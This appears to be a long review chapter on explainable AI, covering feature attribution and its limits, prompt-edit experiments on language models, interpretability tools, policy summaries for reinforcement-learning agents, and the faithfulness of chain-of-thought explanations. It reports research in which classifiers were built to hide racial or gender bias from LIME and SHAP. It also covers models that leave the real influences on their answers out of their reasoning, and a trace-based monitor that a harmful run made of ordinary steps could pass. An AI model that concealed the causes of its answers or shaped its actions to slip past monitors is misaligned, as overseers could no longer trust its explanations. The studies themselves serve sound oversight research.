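Ideally the change should be as small as possible, but "small" is hard to define because there is no obvious way to compare an extra £15,000 of income with two more years at the same address. Wachter and colleagues left the measure of distance open and recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly for what the person can change. An applicant can't become younger, for example. A higher salary might also require a different job, so a realistic counterfactual may have to change both.

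This kind of explanation describes how the model behaves, which may not reflect how the world works. If a lender's model favoured Capricorns, "you would have been refused if you had been born in June" would correctly explain an approval, even though a star sign is a bad reason to grant a loan. Knowing the reason helps anyone who wants to contest the decision.

A counterfactual explanation is also very easy to check by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as claimed, but it covers only one alternative. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Annexe 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions that so many features may be relevant that the chosen set of counterfactuals can seem arbitrary. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have helped, without mentioning that a different address would have helped too.

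### Whether the explanations help people predict

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first experiments designed to isolate the effect of such explanations on simulatability. They used two small neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that used census-style records to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. They tested LIME and four other methods. Of those four, one gave a short rule, such as a word that made a positive rating very likely, one showed a similar example, one changed the input step by step until the answer flipped, and one combined the other three with LIME.

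Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics gave 2,166 responses. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and then one with them. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the model was wrong half the time, because otherwise participants could have scored well by giving the right answer themselves.

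In Hase and Bansal's study, participants without explanations correctly predicted about 63% of the model's answers for film reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20), but on reviews by only 1 point (−9 to 11). The method that showed a similar example raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (1 to 18). The study found no other clear gains, including from combining the methods.

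Even these two gains are fairly weak evidence. The paper's main results contain 20 comparisons, and chance alone would make about one of them look significant at the usual 5% level. The intervals are also wide enough that the other methods could still have useful effects.

Participants rated how well each explanation showed why the system had answered as it did, on a scale from 1 to 7, but these ratings were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so there may be no relationship. LIME got the highest average rating for reviews, although it hardly helped there. Celar and Byrne found a similar mismatch between ratings and predictions in their first experiment with the alcohol app.

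In one failure, the explanations gave reasons for the network's original rating without identifying what it depended on. The network rated a sentence calling a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events" as positive. It rated an altered version, with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other substitutions, as negative. The rule-based explanation was only that "bittersweet" made a positive rating likely, which doesn't help once the word is gone. LIME gave small weights to all the words that changed, so nothing suggested that changing them would reverse the rating. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right.

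### Where the methods break

These methods often run the model on inputs that would never occur. If SHAP fills in a missing age with a value from another applicant, it may create a 19-year-old who has had the same job for 25 years. The ICO notes that SHAP's usual sampling method assumes features are independent, so its explanations are less certain when they are not. LIME's half-deleted sentences are similarly unrealistic. Hase and Bansal defended their own odd film reviews on the grounds that a model will do something with any input, and they wanted to assess everything it might do. That makes sense for a researcher studying a model's full behaviour, but a loan applicant has much less reason to care how the model would treat people who can't exist.

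Such explanations can also make a discriminatory model look harmless. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, including one for German loan applicants, but both methods produced innocuous explanations of them. An auditor should therefore not clear a model based on these explanations alone, especially if its owner knew which method the auditor would use.

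Even if a model isn't built to deceive, the explanation can change while the model and the applicant stay the same. LIME chooses its variants at random, so two runs may give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method was fairly robust to this. The ICO is more concerned about the size of the neighbourhood around the input, because there is no agreed way to define it and small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations.

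The methods also disagree with each other. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they ran into such disagreements in their everyday work. If LIME ranks income first and SHAP ranks address first, the bank has little basis for choosing between them.

### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found a more basic problem. A positive SHAP value for income does not imply that more income would raise the score, and a value of zero does not imply that income makes no difference, though people often read the values this way.

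If a model uses only income, for example, income must get the whole difference between this applicant's score and the average score, because the values have to add up to that difference. If her score is 0.9 and the average is 0.5, income gets 0.4. It gets 0.4 whether a small pay rise would raise her score or, because the model has learned an odd dip just above her salary, lower it. The value comes from comparing her with applicants who may be very different from her, but she wants to know how the model scores people almost exactly like her.

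The theorem generalises this to any method that is "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the values add up to the difference from the average. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, then each feature's value depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that needs access to the model's internals. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any value and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that combines the two. Someone who sees only the value therefore can't tell which behaviour the model has. Whatever rule she uses to read it,

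specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is a person's worst-case chance of being right when the model has the behaviour she is looking for, and specificity is her worst-case chance of being right when it has the alternative. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better than chance on some tables but not on others. No method did well on images.

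Their remedy is to ask the question directly. Someone who wants to know whether income matters can try several incomes and see what happens. Suppose the output can't change faster than some rate L, the range of values to test has width δ, and ε is the smallest change worth detecting. With n runs at random values, the chance of detecting a real effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of features tested together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for ten. This is manageable for a loan model if the bank allows it, but hopeless for every pixel in a photograph.

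### What defenders can say

The theorem doesn't affect SHAP's own guarantee, which is that Shapley values divide the difference between one score and the average in the only way that meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions. They correctly explain how this applicant came to score 0.7 above the average, but it is a mistake to use them to answer a different question, such as what she should change. Bilodeau and colleagues also accept that the theorem applies only to models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Attribution methods work properly on a plain linear scorecard.

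Another reply is to assign credit to groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has its own impossibility proof, in which attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. But it also has a positive result for attribution to groups, so giving income and job title a joint score, instead of trying to separate them, may help.

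*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, and proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less. That would spare engineers some confusion, though two methods can agree and both be wrong.

These methods have worked best for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on posts from the same collection, but only 57% accurate on ordinary web pages about the two subjects. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion but appeared almost entirely in the atheist examples. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, then used LIME's explanations to mark words that the classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this, each taking under four minutes,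 produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, accept this use but want the field to stop using simpler models to explain opaque ones to their users, and to have experts check the system's outputs instead. They argue that if the simple model matched the original completely, the original would not be opaque, so the match must be imperfect or nobody knows how good it is. But an imperfect match can still be good enough for a particular purpose, and anyone who can run the model can test how good it is. The explanation can then serve as a hypothesis to test, as when LIME found the word "Posting" and the poor results on other web pages confirmed that something was wrong.

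### Changing the prompt

Good hypotheses are harder to find for language models, because a prompt can be any text and has no fixed list of features to vary. Deleting single words will not reveal that a model misread the tone of a request. The same prompt can also produce different responses, so an investigator has to look for stable averages, as Ashby suggested.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August 2026, handed this work to other language models. Their system, CHIVE, has four steps:

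1. Sample. The researchers run the model under study on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
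3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments, some of them to rule out rival explanations.
4. Verify. A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers discard those with low scores.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script for an animation. The script included a function, randomNum, with two parameters named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero to one less than "max", then adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it can return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared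 in only 1 of 30.

The other experiments narrowed down the cause:

| Prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
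| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The names caused Gemma's errors, mostly when both suggested limits. The rest of the script had little effect. This behavioural explanation also predicts how Gemma will respond to untested names.

The agent's written account was less reliable than its measurements. It listed the request to look for bugs under "negative evidence", because the mistake often survived, although the request had cut the rate in half. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they do not treat them as the truth. They score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits. (Those measurements also depend on a language model, which decides whether each response shows the behaviour.)

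CHIVE can also find causes that a model's own written reasoning leaves out. When Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

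### Looking inside did not help

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features.

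The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only clear cases, in which the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. In some runs the predictor could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

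They scored the predictor by how often it would give a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that didn't, so that guessing would score 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the results were:

| What the predictor had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 |

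The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, or when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the predictor. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of the tools, and its score with the natural-language autoencoder fell from 0.793 to 0.654. Changing the tools' settings made no difference.

The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor changed its verdict on 16% of the edits that altered the behaviour and 10% of those that didn't, usually towards "no effect". This made it wrong more often about the first group and right more often about the second, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but hardly ever connected them. Of the 479 edits checked from the first group, only three had a description that explicitly stated the cause.

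Sometimes the descriptions were misleading. A user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool mentioned in the prompt. The predictor was right before it consulted the autoencoder. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

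Access to internals may still be useful despite these results, because the tools tested could only read a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter the activations, since altering them comes close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to forecast. They also did not test methods that trace a computation through the model's parameters. Nobody knows how well even the best possible predictor could do, since some effects may be impossible to foresee.

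The same kinds of tool had also helped in earlier studies, where an investigator had to discover a hidden habit or secret that researchers had trained into a model. An implanted secret tends to show up in the activations as something absent from the prompt. But in the cases CHIVE finds, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters.

Anyone who can run the model can try the edit instead of predicting its result. The comparison matters for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it detected signs of a test without saying so. Developers use these tools for such questions, and the tools' failure on cases with known answers is a reason to be cautious about their results.

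### Training models on the results

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data, and each investigation costs about a dollar or two. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at this on new cases, including kinds of conversation they had not trained on, and nearly matched Opus 4.8.

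The models also improved on a different test, in which users asked for a moral verdict and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it wasn't. The larger model still missed most of the cases where its verdict would change.

The models' improvement probably did not come from special knowledge of themselves. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Apparently, any outsider could have learned the same things from the same record of behaviour.

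Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model got better at reporting when a planted hint had influenced its answer, from 59% correct to 68%, but the smaller one did not improve. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the trained models' explanations to other models predicting the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weaker predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which made the strongest predictors less accurate than they were with the conversation alone.

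## Showing people a selection of an agent's choices

An agent such as a self-driving car or a game-playing program makes thousands of choices in a row, whereas a loan model gives each applicant one answer. Each of the agent's choices affects the situations it meets next, and an explanation of one choice reveals little about the others. Someone deciding whether to depend on the agent needs to know its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, but in a learned agent that rule is often a neural network that nobody can read.

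People can watch an agent to learn how it behaves, but their time is limited. Much of what they see will be dull, such as a car sitting in traffic for an hour, and the situations where a mistake would be serious may never come up. So someone has to choose which moments to show them.

Most methods for selecting which choices to show were built for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward, such as points in a game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 29 works that summarise policies, most of them by showing short sequences of behaviour. Many of these methods use Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the future reward it will collect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards.

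### Picking out the important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing the moments when the agent's choice matters most. They measure the importance of a situation, or state, by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here s is the state and a stands for each action available in it. Suppose an agent playing Pacman can go left or right:

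| State | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor, no ghosts nearby | 820 | 800 | 20 |
| Ghost close by on the right | 790 | 150 | 640 |

Viewers learn little from watching the agent in the corridor, where either move is acceptable. A clip of the agent near the ghost is more useful because a wrong turn there would lose it most of its future points.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent through 50 games and computes the importance of every state. It keeps a list of the five most important states so far, replacing the least important of them whenever it finds a more important one. For each state on the list, it saves a clip of 40 consecutive states, including the ten after the important one, so that viewers can see how the agent got into the situation and what happened next. After adding a state, it skips the next 50, since otherwise all five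 clips might show the same encounter.

The clips could still show five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one on the list, and replaces the listed state if the new one is more important. A moderately important state can then keep its place as long as no similar state is more important.

### Choosing a Pacman player

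To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, so one agent in each pair was better. Forty people recruited online watched clips of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Everyone saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, clips chosen at random, and the first clips the agent produced, as if the viewer had watched until time ran out.

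Viewers' odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was clear only when viewers compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any clips, while random clips were enough to separate the weakest from the strongest. The first clips were especially misleading when viewers compared the weakest and strongest agents. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and viewers expected it to die soon.

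A second experiment, with 48 people, compared both versions of HIGHLIGHTS with random clips. The odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with the basic version as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The variety helped most with the two weakest agents, because the weakest agent's clips included one in which a ghost caught it.

People's confidence did not reliably track their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it left out.

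These experiments tested whether people could pick the better of two agents, which is easier than predicting what either would do in a new situation. Amir and Amir left tests of prediction (simulatability) for later work.

### Deciding when to take control

A person supervising a self-driving car has to decide when to take the wheel. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia et al., 2018) aims to help by showing people the agent's "critical states", which are states where the best action's Q-value exceeds the average by more than a set threshold.

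Using the average instead of the lowest value makes a difference when one action is always terrible. Suppose a car can hold its speed, brake or swerve into a barrier:

| | Empty road | Car ahead brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of holding speed | 100 | 0 |
| Q-value of braking | 98 | 100 |
| Q-value of swerving | 0 | 0 |
| Highest minus lowest | 100 | 100 |
| Highest minus average | 34 | 67 |
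| Highest minus second highest | 2 | 100 |

The original HIGHLIGHTS formula gives the empty road the same importance as the emergency, because the car could hit the barrier in both situations. Amir and Amir acknowledged this weakness. In 2020, Huber and colleagues proposed a version that subtracts the second-highest value, which separates the two situations most sharply in this example.

Huang and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows the task and has watched what the agent does in its critical states. If she sees it do something wrong there, she can refuse to use it. If she goes ahead, they argue, she can decide when to intervene as follows:

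- If she doesn't think the current state is critical, she can leave the agent alone, because its choice hardly matters.
- If the state is critical both to her and by the agent's Q-values, she should also leave it alone, because she has already seen and approved what it does there.
- If she thinks the state is critical but the agent's Q-values don't mark it as such, she should take control.

For example, a car's critical states might include red lights and pedestrians on a crossing, but not pedestrians stepping into the road elsewhere. Its passenger should then be ready to brake when someone steps out away from a crossing. But she has to work this out from a handful of examples, and Huang and colleagues concede that this puts a considerable burden on her.

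Their first study suggests that people find it difficult. They showed 72 people sets of critical states for the video game Pong, assembled by hand so that each set contained at most one error. People who saw the agent make a wrong move trusted it much less. But leaving out a critical state, which should also have been a warning, did not significantly reduce trust, and there was only weak evidence that it made people take control more often. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour also took control needlessly, in a state much like one they had watched the agent handle well.

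The second study used two neural networks trained to steer a car on a simulated highway. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and also failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw each network's behaviour in ten critical states, in random states or in a continuous one-minute drive. Only those who saw critical states took control from the worse network significantly more often than from the better one. They also trusted the better network more, but that difference was not significant. They took control less often overall than the other groups, even from the worse network, so seeing critical states made people better at telling the networks apart but also more willing to rely on both.

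### What the clips leave out

Q-values come from inside the agent, so someone with only black-box access can't read them. Huang and colleagues also define a state as critical if the policy nearly always chooses the same few actions there. An outsider could estimate this by putting the agent in the same state many times. However, this definition works only if the agent varies its actions when the choice doesn't matter, as Huang and colleagues had trained theirs to do. If an agent always took the same action in a given state, every state would seem critical.

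Even someone who can read the Q-values may choose the wrong clips, because Q-values are only estimates. A car that hadn't learned to stop at red lights might assign nearly equal values to stopping and driving on. HIGHLIGHTS would then rate red lights as unimportant and leave them out, although they are what a passenger most needs to see. Amir and Amir recognised that a weak agent's estimates may be wrong about which states are important, and suggested combining the estimates of several agents.

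Rare failures can also be missing simply because they didn't happen in the games the clips were taken from. If an agent fails badly in one game out of 1,000, a sample of 50 games has only about a 5% chance of including such a failure. The clips also don't show how often each situation arises, so viewers may give too much weight to a dramatic but unusual event.

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) compared 11 ways of choosing clips. Their agents played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. The researchers told participants that they were watching human players and asked where each player needed more practice. The researchers then compared the answers of 77 people with where the agents had died, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch).

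One agent could see cars from further away than the others. People who saw only its rarely visited states badly misjudged where it struggled (a mismatch of 0.75), and people who saw its most promising moments also misjudged this (0.47). Showing a mixture of common and rare states brought the mismatch down to 0.04. Another agent had learned to avoid the river because of a heavy penalty for falling in, so it never got across. None of the 11 methods gave people an accurate idea of where this agent died, and the lowest mismatch was 0.44. The mixture is still useful to outsiders, because they can count how often an agent visits each state using only a record of its behaviour.

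### Written summaries

People who watch clips of an agent have to find the patterns in its behaviour themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to find them instead. They ran each agent through 50 episodes, or complete attempts at a task, in simple grid worlds where it had to, for example, find a key and unlock a door. A program described everything the agent saw and did in plain sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then read this log, along with the running score, and wrote ten summaries of the agent's behaviour. Admoni and colleagues chose one that was fairly typical of the ten, but not so typical that it contained only general statements.

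Some of what the model wrote is easy to check. For example, it wrote that one agent usually unlocked the door in 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25. It described another agent, which could see only the squares around it, as following the wall on its right until it met an obstacle.

Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents, each about two minutes long, and wrote summaries. With half marks for partial matches, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the model's points. But one of the model's summaries included the claim that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", and none of the students who assessed it agreed. The model may have invented this pattern. The students' agreement is also a limited test of whether a summary is true, because a two-minute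 video could easily miss a rare habit that appeared in the log.

In a further study, 192 people compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and 75.5% preferred the text. They then read or watched a summary and tried to identify the agent it described from three short videos. The text gave them no significant advantage for any of the three agents, although it made them more confident for one agent.

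The language model was given only the log, so any reasons in its text were guesses from the agent's behaviour. Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions, and one thought it revealed the agent's code. A written summary can therefore go beyond the evidence, and this is harder to notice than in a clip.

### Graphs of intentions

Other methods turn the record into a graph that anyone can recompute. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) builds on intention-aware policy graphs, a method from 2025. The investigator sorts the agent's recorded situations into a manageable number of types and counts how often each action led from one type to another. The investigator also proposes a "desire" that might guide the agent, defined as taking a certain action in a certain kind of situation. The agent's "intention" is the probability that it will eventually do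 this, summed over all the paths that lead there.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. On the record, it slows down 80% of the time, and then lets the pedestrian cross 95% of the time. When it doesn't slow down, it still stops at the last moment in 10% of cases. Its intention to give way is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78

Montese and colleagues have applied the method to data from real driving scenes, where it can also identify bad behaviour, such as ignoring stop signs. If a car brakes sharply when another cuts in, the explanation from the graph might be that the car had a high intention to avoid a collision and achieved this by stopping.

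The investigator has to propose the desires, so the graph can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. Several goals may also fit the same actions, which is a problem for any attempt to infer goals from behaviour. Montese points out that the number mixes what the agent chooses with what its surroundings make easy. For example, a car in a traffic jam would seem to have a strong intention to stop. Montese's remedy, still in development, is to compare the number with the highest it could have reached if the agent had always acted to fulfil the desire.

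### Maps of what language-model agents do

Language models increasingly act as agents too, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor to carry out tasks. Each run leaves a trace, a log of the agent's steps. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) condense large collections of traces into a finite-state machine, a diagram of states joined by arrows.

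They first label each message in a trace by activity, such as search, edit or execute. They then build a tree in which every different sequence of activities has its own branch. If an agent receives a request, searches, edits, searches again and executes, its branch contains two points for "search". Next they merge points that share the same latest activity, so the two searches become one state and the diagram gains a loop between searching and editing. Finally, they remove any arrow that appears only once in the collection, unless it is the only way out of a state.

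The diagrams for 12 public datasets had between 7 and 43 states and accounted for at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. They also helped GPT-4.1 mini predict the next step in traces from a shop's customer service agent. It was right 27.6% of the time when given only the trace so far, and 65.1% of the time when also given a short list of likely next steps taken from the diagram. The full diagram helped less (52.2%), apparently because the extra detail made the useful part harder to find. Cho and colleagues chose the short format using this same dataset, which inflates the result, but on seven other datasets the format also beat a rival kind of summary built only from successful runs.

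The diagrams can also help to predict which runs will fail. Cho and colleagues measured this by how often a failed run was rated riskier than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.94, for a telecoms customer service agent, and the score for SWE-agent, which repairs software, was 0.80. Warnings during a run were less accurate, with a score of only 0.66 a quarter of the way through SWE-agent's runs. Because 84% of those runs failed, an alarm that went off every time would have done slightly better than their monitor on F1, a standard measure that combines missed failures and false alarms.

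Cho and colleagues also built one diagram from the traces of four language models, and it fitted every step the models took. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape the pattern of behaviour more than the choice of model does. The perfect fit is weak evidence for this, since a diagram built from all four models' traces should fit all four. The diagrams built for each model separately shared most of their arrows, which is stronger evidence.

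These diagrams show an agent's routine better than its rare mistakes. If an agent deletes a customer's records once in thousands of runs, the last step in building the diagram may remove the arrow for that deletion. The labels also leave out what each step contained, so a harmless command and a destructive one may both appear as "execute". Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram would accept a harmful run designed to take ordinary steps in an ordinary order.

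*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses diagrams to show which robots in a team did which tasks and in what order. When robots act independently, there may be no record of which of two tasks came first, so the diagrams leave such pairs unordered. The accompanying text uses "may" for these pairs, as in "task B may need to be completed" before task C. In a user study, these summaries helped participants answer questions about what the robots did.

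### Showing where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two self-driving cars could watch highlights of each. But two good agents will often rate the same situations as important and do the same thing in them, so their highlights may look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) therefore select clips of situations where the agents choose different actions. Saulières found only two works that compare policies in the literature up to 2024, including this one.

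The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm lets one agent play while checking, at every step, which action the other would choose. When their choices differ, the second agent plays on alone for a few steps. The algorithm then returns it to the point where they disagreed, and the second agent resumes following the first. The agents later swap roles, because the one in control determines which situations come up.

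Many disagreements are trivial, such as overtaking on the left or on the right. To find the ones that matter, the algorithm compares where the two agents end up:

importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the last states the two agents reach, and V is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is, after the estimates are put on the same scale. The result is high when both agents rate one outcome above the other. Finding the disagreements requires only the agents' actions, but ranking them this way requires the agents' Q-values.

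In the first study, 74 people compared pairs of Frogger agents, drawn from three with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Those who saw separate highlights of each agent often failed to pick the better one, even when it scored twice as much. Many thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. People who saw clips of the two agents disagreeing did significantly better on all three pairs.

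The results were less clear when 45 people judged how agents drove on a highway, for example which one gave more priority to keeping its distance. Showing disagreements had a significant advantage over showing highlights in one comparison, but Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to the highlights, which happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane. In another comparison, the disagreement clips may have misled people by showing an agent speeding along an empty lane, which made it look less careful about distance than it was. With only five clips per summary, one unrepresentative clip can determine what people conclude.

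### Showing what an update changed

Developers also change agents that people already use, sometimes in response to the users' own corrections. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can tell if such a change was an improvement. In each of five rounds, the 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid containing lava, and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed a new policy, the one from a set trained in advance that best matched the corrections so far. The instructions warned that updates could make the agent worse.

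One group received only a notice of each update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the most revealing board correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% of the time for people who saw the board they had corrected. Solomon and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people's tendency to assume that their feedback helps. But a policy can get better on one board and worse on most others, so some people who accepted a bad update may have correctly judged what they saw. The assumption is also often right, since 65% of updates improved the average score in the group that had no choice.

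People who saw the revealing board were no more satisfied with the demonstrations than the other groups. They gave lower ratings than the same-board group for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback. But they made better use of the agent at the end, when they chose whether to play for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. This was the only group in which people who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't, a sign of calibrated trust.

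Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because the game had a known scoring rule. The owner of a household robot may care about things that no score measures, such as whether the robot startles the dog, so a demonstration chosen by score could leave out changes that matter to the owner.

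## Asking a language model to explain itself

People have to watch a Pacman agent to work out what it is doing, but they can ask a language model why it gave an answer. If a chatbot advises someone not to take out a loan, she can type "Why?" and get a fluent reply, called a self-explanation, in seconds. The model produces this reply the same way it produced the advice, by predicting text one piece at a time, so the reply also needs checking. It may identify what led to the advice, or it may only give the reasons people usually give for such advice.

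A model can explain an answer after giving it (a post-hoc explanation) or write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought reasoning). Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than a post-hoc explanation, because the answer depends partly on it. But it can still leave out an important influence, or support an answer that something else had already determined.

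A model's later account of its answer can also leave out reasoning that affected it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that insert a sentence into a model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted reasoning affects what the models write, but they don't disclose its influence.

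### The hint test

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's answer, which makes it hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues addressed this by introducing a cause themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of their experiments, in which the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was listed first. Models then chose the first option more often on new questions. In tests of this kind, the models gave reasons for the answer without mentioning the cause the researchers had introduced.

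Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test on reasoning models. In one question, the model has to name the culture, once called the temple-mound builders, that lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, a model correctly answers "Mississippian". They then add a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam". If the model switches to Hohokam, a second language model reads its reasoning and judges whether it identifies the professor's opinion as an influence on the choice, rather than just repeating it.

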